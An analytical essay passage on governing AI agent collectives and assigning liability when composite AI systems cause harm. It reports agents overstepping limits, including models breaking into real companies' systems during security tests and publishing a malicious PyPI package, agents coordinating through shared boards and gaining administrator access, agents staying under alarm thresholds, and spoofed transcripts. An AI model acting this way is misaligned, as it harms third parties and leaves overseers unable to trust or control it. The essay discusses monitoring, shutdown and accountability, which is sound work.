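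*Monitoring and oversight*, the third layer, includes automatic systems that watch for sudden changes in the whole group. OpenAI says its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests. But alerts also need a quick response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. DeepMind's agents needed only 27 minutes to finish the remaining problems, so some responses will have to be automatic.

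An automatic alarm also needs a good trigger. The DeepMind group solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the flaw appeared and 1.26 afterwards, so an alarm set at three times the normal rate would not have gone off. Agents that know the limit can also stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want the limits to change and to remain secret from them.

The fourth layer is *regulation*, which includes liability, insurance and compulsory reporting of incidents. The wiki case is a good argument for compulsory reporting, since outsiders had to discover it. According to Fortune (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the case proved the need for mandatory rules. A reporting rule would help other website owners recognise the same behaviour, but a company can only report what it knows its agents are doing. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days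 after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The case for using several layers of control depends on the layers failing independently. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 gets through all four. But if a single cause disables all four in 1% of cases, at least one in 100 gets through. In the Hugging Face incident, the normal harness, the automatic reviewer and the monitors of written reasoning were all missing at once because OpenAI had not extended its usual protections to these internal tests.

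The proposal also has a more basic tension, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and every channel through which they do so is a possible way out. Even read-only access gave the wiki agents a way out. Most of the proposed mechanisms still need to be built and tested. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced, with several partners, up to $10 million for research on such problems.

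### How to stop a collective that spans several operators

So far, one company has been able to stop its agents because it ran the computers that their models needed. Early on 12 July, many of the Hugging Face attackers, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* similarly concluded that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but couldn't make them very resistant to a determined shutdown.

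That advantage disappears if the agents run on open-weight models, on computers that belong to many operators. Stopping such a group would require at least the following:

1. *Find every member and everything it has started.* An agent may have created other agents or left programs running. Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent digital identity for each agent, tied to a legal owner and passed on to any agents it creates. This would help with agents in the official market, but not with those that never registered.
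2. *Stop them at nearly the same time.* If operators stopped 99% of 1,200 agents, 12 would remain. The July board grew from one message to more than 50 agents within a few hours.
3. *Cancel their access.* Any surviving agent can use a password that another has shared. Hugging Face therefore had to revoke its keys and also contact Modal, a cloud company where the agents had taken over a customer's workspace.
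4. *Block their shared memory.* Erasing OpenAI's first board gained only a few days. Later agents rediscovered the second one and took up its system of digital signatures. Operators should cut agents off from such records but keep copies for investigators.

If the agents' memory is on a public website, the fourth step needs the owner's cooperation, and a volunteer who runs a wiki may not know whom to call. Operators would need an emergency contact at every major AI company and cloud provider, and an agreement on what evidence justifies a stop. They would also need a safe way to restart, because the same group of agents might be running a hospital's appointments.

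Somebody must have the authority to order all this, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture a central control system and disable it or use it as a weapon. The risk from agents is realistic, since OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The controls for stopping agents should therefore run on separate systems that the agents can't reach, and no single organisation should be able to use all of them alone. Companies could test these controls on a harmless group of agents spread across several operators by ordering an unannounced stop and counting how many agents are still running an hour later.

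## Who is responsible for what a composite system does

Stopping a group of agents limits the damage but doesn't determine who is responsible for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case from Australia in which a user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The user, the company that built the agent, the developer of its model and the cloud provider may all have contributed, although none of them decided to hack anything.

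### Too many contributors, or nobody in control

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming everyone treats an official who objected like one who pushed the policy through. He argued for judging each person by what they contributed and whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

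The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, the "responsibility gap". People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because that person could have predicted and controlled what it did. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame, so society must either stop using it or accept the gap.

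Better records can help with the problem of many hands, because they can help identify the people responsible. They can't close a responsibility gap, because even a perfect record would only show that everyone had acted reasonably. A responsibility gap can arise with one person and one learning machine, and the problem of many hands can arise among a thousand clerks with typewriters, but a composite system can have both. Tomašev and colleagues mention only the problem of many hands, which they say makes accountability hard to track in large groups of agents.

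### The Anthropic test incidents

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 illustrate both problems. Each involved a single instance of Claude rather than a group of agents, but more than one organisation had built the system around it. In each "capture the flag" exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected.

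Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, its written reasoning had called such an attack "NOT okay" on the real internet.
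- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

| Role | Who filled it | Contribution to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four versions of Claude | Explained away evidence that the systems were real, or attacked them anyway |
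| Developer | Anthropic | Trained models with these tendencies and ran them without the usual safeguards against hacking |
| Test builder | Irregular | Chose a company name that matched a real web domain, and left the internet connected |
| Operator | Anthropic | Gave the model false information about the internet, didn't check the isolation, and had no live monitoring that could stop a run |

The two companies describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems Claude could attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in the exercise with the real company's name, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model would find its target. Both accounts could be true, because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But the difference matters for blame, because a model that ignores a clear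 boundary is more at fault than one that was never given a boundary.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. It withdrew this view in September, partly because of experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence about whether the model was in a simulation. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the edits made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the proof that it wasn't in one was unmistakable. This moves part of the blame from Anthropic as operator to Anthropic as developer.

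The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner built all four tests. OpenAI has confirmed that one of its models also attacked a real website because of a misconfiguration at Irregular. These explanations are compatible, because no model could have attacked a real company without internet access, but the great majority of runs with access caused no harm.

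There was probably no true responsibility gap here. Nobody could have predicted which run would go wrong, but a company that does enough runs can expect rare events to happen. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs have a 35% chance of producing at least one, and 141,006 runs are almost certain to. Anthropic didn't know the rate in advance, but it had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. It has also admitted that live monitoring and careful checks of internet access would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

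### Four ways to assign responsibility

The simplest approach is to blame whoever builds or runs the orchestrator, because they choose the agents, tasks and permissions. These tests had no orchestrator, but Irregular and Anthropic's evaluation staff had the same kind of control, so under this approach they would be responsible and the staff who trained the models would not. But people who control the arrangement may not know what is wrong with the model inside it. When Anthropic simulated the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, yet Anthropic had not found a problem this serious in its own tests before release. An outside firm that built a harness around the model would have had even less chance of finding it. This approach also leaves nobody to blame when agents organise themselves without permission, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

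Another approach shares responsibility along the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, proposes a model state law under which developers, distributors and deployers could be "jointly and severally" liable. A victim could collect the full sum from any one of them, and that company would have to recover the others' shares from them. The break-in victims could sue Anthropic, Irregular or both, without first working out which company did what.

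The institute wants each party's share to reflect its actual contribution to the harm, but there may be no fact that fixes the shares. Suppose a break-in required three failures: an open internet connection, a prompt without limits, and a reckless model. Preventing any one would have prevented the break-in, so each seems to account for 100% of the harm. Game theorists often divide such a total with the *Shapley value*. For every order in which the failures could have occurred, this method assigns the harm to the last one. Each failure comes last in a third of the orders, so Irregular would bear one third for the connection and Anthropic two thirds for the prompt and the model. But if a court also blames Anthropic for a fourth necessary failure, the lack of live monitoring, Anthropic's share rises to three quarters, though the event is the same. Courts therefore have to judge how serious each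 failure was, as well as whether it contributed.

A different answer is to hold the company responsible as a group agent, in List and Pettit's sense. Pettit argued in 2007 that a group is fit for blame if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the reasons on each side, and can control what it does. A company can meet these conditions even when no employee has done anything seriously wrong, for instance because each knew only some of the facts. On this view, Anthropic is responsible for sending an unsafeguarded model into an environment it hadn't checked, whether or not any employee is to blame. The company seems to accept something like this, since it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

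Holding a company responsible works less well when a failure involves more than one company. Anthropic and Irregular each believed something false about the test because of a misunderstanding between them. They had no shared procedure for forming beliefs or making decisions, so they were two group agents rather than one. Composite systems often combine the work of many firms, and a failure that arises between them may not be any one firm's responsibility. Fines also fall partly on shareholders and employees who had no part in the decision.

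The last option gives the AI system itself some legal standing. This could mean an entity that owns property, like the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, or just legal duties without any rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* makes the case for duties:

1. Employers have to pay for certain wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some scholars want to apply this rule to the owners of AI agents.
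2. The rule applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong.
3. An agent can commit one only if it has a legal duty to breach.
4. So if agents have no duties, the employer rule has nothing to work on.

Under such a rule, Opus 4.7 would have breached a duty not to enter a real company's systems without permission, and Anthropic would have to pay. The research model would have breached it too, although its decision to stop might reduce the damages.

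But an agent has no money, and the instance that did the damage has usually shut down by the time anyone sues. If the law treats the agent as the wrongdoer, its owner may try to avoid liability by blaming it. Imposing duties on the agent avoids this problem if the owner always has to pay. A simpler rule, making the company pay for whatever its agents do, also avoids it. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute applies that rule to catastrophic harms, without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

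Joint liability seems the best of these options for compensation, because victims shouldn't have to sort through two companies' test procedures before anyone pays them. It does little to determine moral blame. Thompson's method is better for that, and by its standard Anthropic is most to blame, since it filled two of the roles and could have checked the third.

### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

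The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. It treats a model as part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act also distinguishes *providers*, who develop a model or system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use a system in their work.

A harness builder that trains no model is usually the provider of a system, and wrapping software around a model doesn't by itself make the builder the model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, even a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a harness uses no training compute. The model's provider must give the harness builder enough technical information to understand what the model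 can and can't do. If the builder runs the finished agent in its own business, it is both the system's provider and its deployer.

If the system screens job applicants, it counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. The duties are far lighter for a general-purpose coding agent, but a customer who uses such an agent to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. A firm that supplies a component of someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and help, unless the firm offers the component under a free and open-source licence.

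Some of the Act's dates have changed since it passed in 2024. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply that same month, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The agreed dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

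The Act would probably do little for the victims of the Anthropic tests, even if they were in Europe. It largely exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests set up outside a simulation to gather data. A simulation that accidentally affects the real world hardly fits that definition. The Act also regulates companies without giving victims a right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

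### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation and clearly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Member states have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts still apply rules from 1985 to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

The directive is much stricter with harness builders than the AI Act is when it comes to composite products. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, even if the defect came from a component that another company made. The component's manufacturer is also liable if its defect made the whole product defective. A company that sells an agent built on another firm's model is therefore a manufacturer, and it may have to pay for the model's defects even though it didn't train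 the model. The victim can sue either company for the full amount.

Courts must also consider how a product will foreseeably interact with other products. This requirement could help when agents that are safe separately are dangerous together. Software that volunteers develop and share outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data they don't use for work. The companies in the Anthropic incidents could not claim for stolen credentials or business records, and their customers could not claim just because somebody saw their data. The person who lost a place in the fitness class could not claim either.

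### American law and the SAFE AI Act

The United States has no federal liability law written for AI, so lawyers have looked at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses whether a company could be liable under it when an autonomous agent does the hacking. The law requires intent, and according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes a break-in. In August an appeals court found that Amazon's claim against Perplexity under this law was unlikely to succeed. Perplexity's agents had entered customers' accounts, but they were acting for human users. Anthropic's staff intended Claude to attack a fictional company, but Opus 4.7 deliberately attacked a real one that it took to be part of the exercise, so it isn't clear whose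 intent a court should examine.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, would deal with such cases more directly. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and two other members published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Anthropic incidents fit this description well, and a victim would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

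This rule would probably not cover a harness builder who trains no model, because it places liability on the model's developer. That is almost the reverse of the European directive, which makes the harness builder answer for the model. If a flaw in the harness caused the harm, the American rule might make the model's developer pay for another company's mistake. A harness builder could still face claims under state law, since the bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

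Other American proposals draw the boundary differently. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, the developer counts as the manufacturer unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others. That would include a harness builder who runs agents for customers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan under which third parties could more easily take an AI developer to court. For all of these bills, legislators will have to settle whether a victim must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under such a negligence rule, Anthropic's own list of missed precautions would help its victims prove their case, but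 smaller companies may never publish one.

### What records would let a court establish

Under any of these rules, a court has to find out what happened, starting with whose agent did it. The digital identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose, each tied to a legal owner, would usually show this. Irregular says that models from several of its customers were involved in the incident with the real company's name. Without identities, the owner of that website could see that somebody had broken in, but might struggle to show which customer's model copied which data. With identities, the victim would know whom to sue, but not whether the owner, the model's developer or the harness builder was at fault.

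The court needs logs of the agent's instructions, actions and results to establish who was at fault. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short. Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence.

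Missing evidence can count against a company under the new Product Liability Directive. If a victim has a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose its evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology is too complex for them to prove it. A harness builder therefore has a good reason to keep logs even where no law requires them.

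Logs are useful only if agents can't change them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. One remedy is an append-only log, which a separate system writes and nobody can edit afterwards. But even an authentic log doesn't show everything a court might want to know. Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that the environment was a simulation, and it had at first persuaded Anthropic too. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes the same difficulty in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which could not yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

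Reruns can provide better evidence. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 partway through its attack and added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Courts test causation in a similar way, by asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. The result suggests that a clear statement of scope would have prevented at least some of the attacks, and that the lack of one was therefore a cause. To repeat the test, an independent expert would need the same version of the model, the full record of the run and a copy of the tools, so companies would have to preserve all three after an incident.

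Separating powers within a system would produce a different kind of evidence. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that one part of a system set the rules for a task, another carry it out, and a third check the result before it has any effect. Each part would have a verified identity and leave signed records. In the Anthropic tests, this would have meant that one party signed a list of permitted targets and another certified that the internet was off. A court could then see which statement was false and who had signed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks for similar but simpler measures from outside testers, who have to verify the isolation before every test, state what the model may attack, and monitor each run as it happens.

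Ruan's version relies on a blockchain and a digital token from Ruan's own foundation, but ordinary signed records could establish the same facts. Separation also adds contributors, which is how the problem of many hands arises. Separation helps a court only if each contributor has a defined job and the power to refuse, and the checker is independent enough to notice what the others missed.
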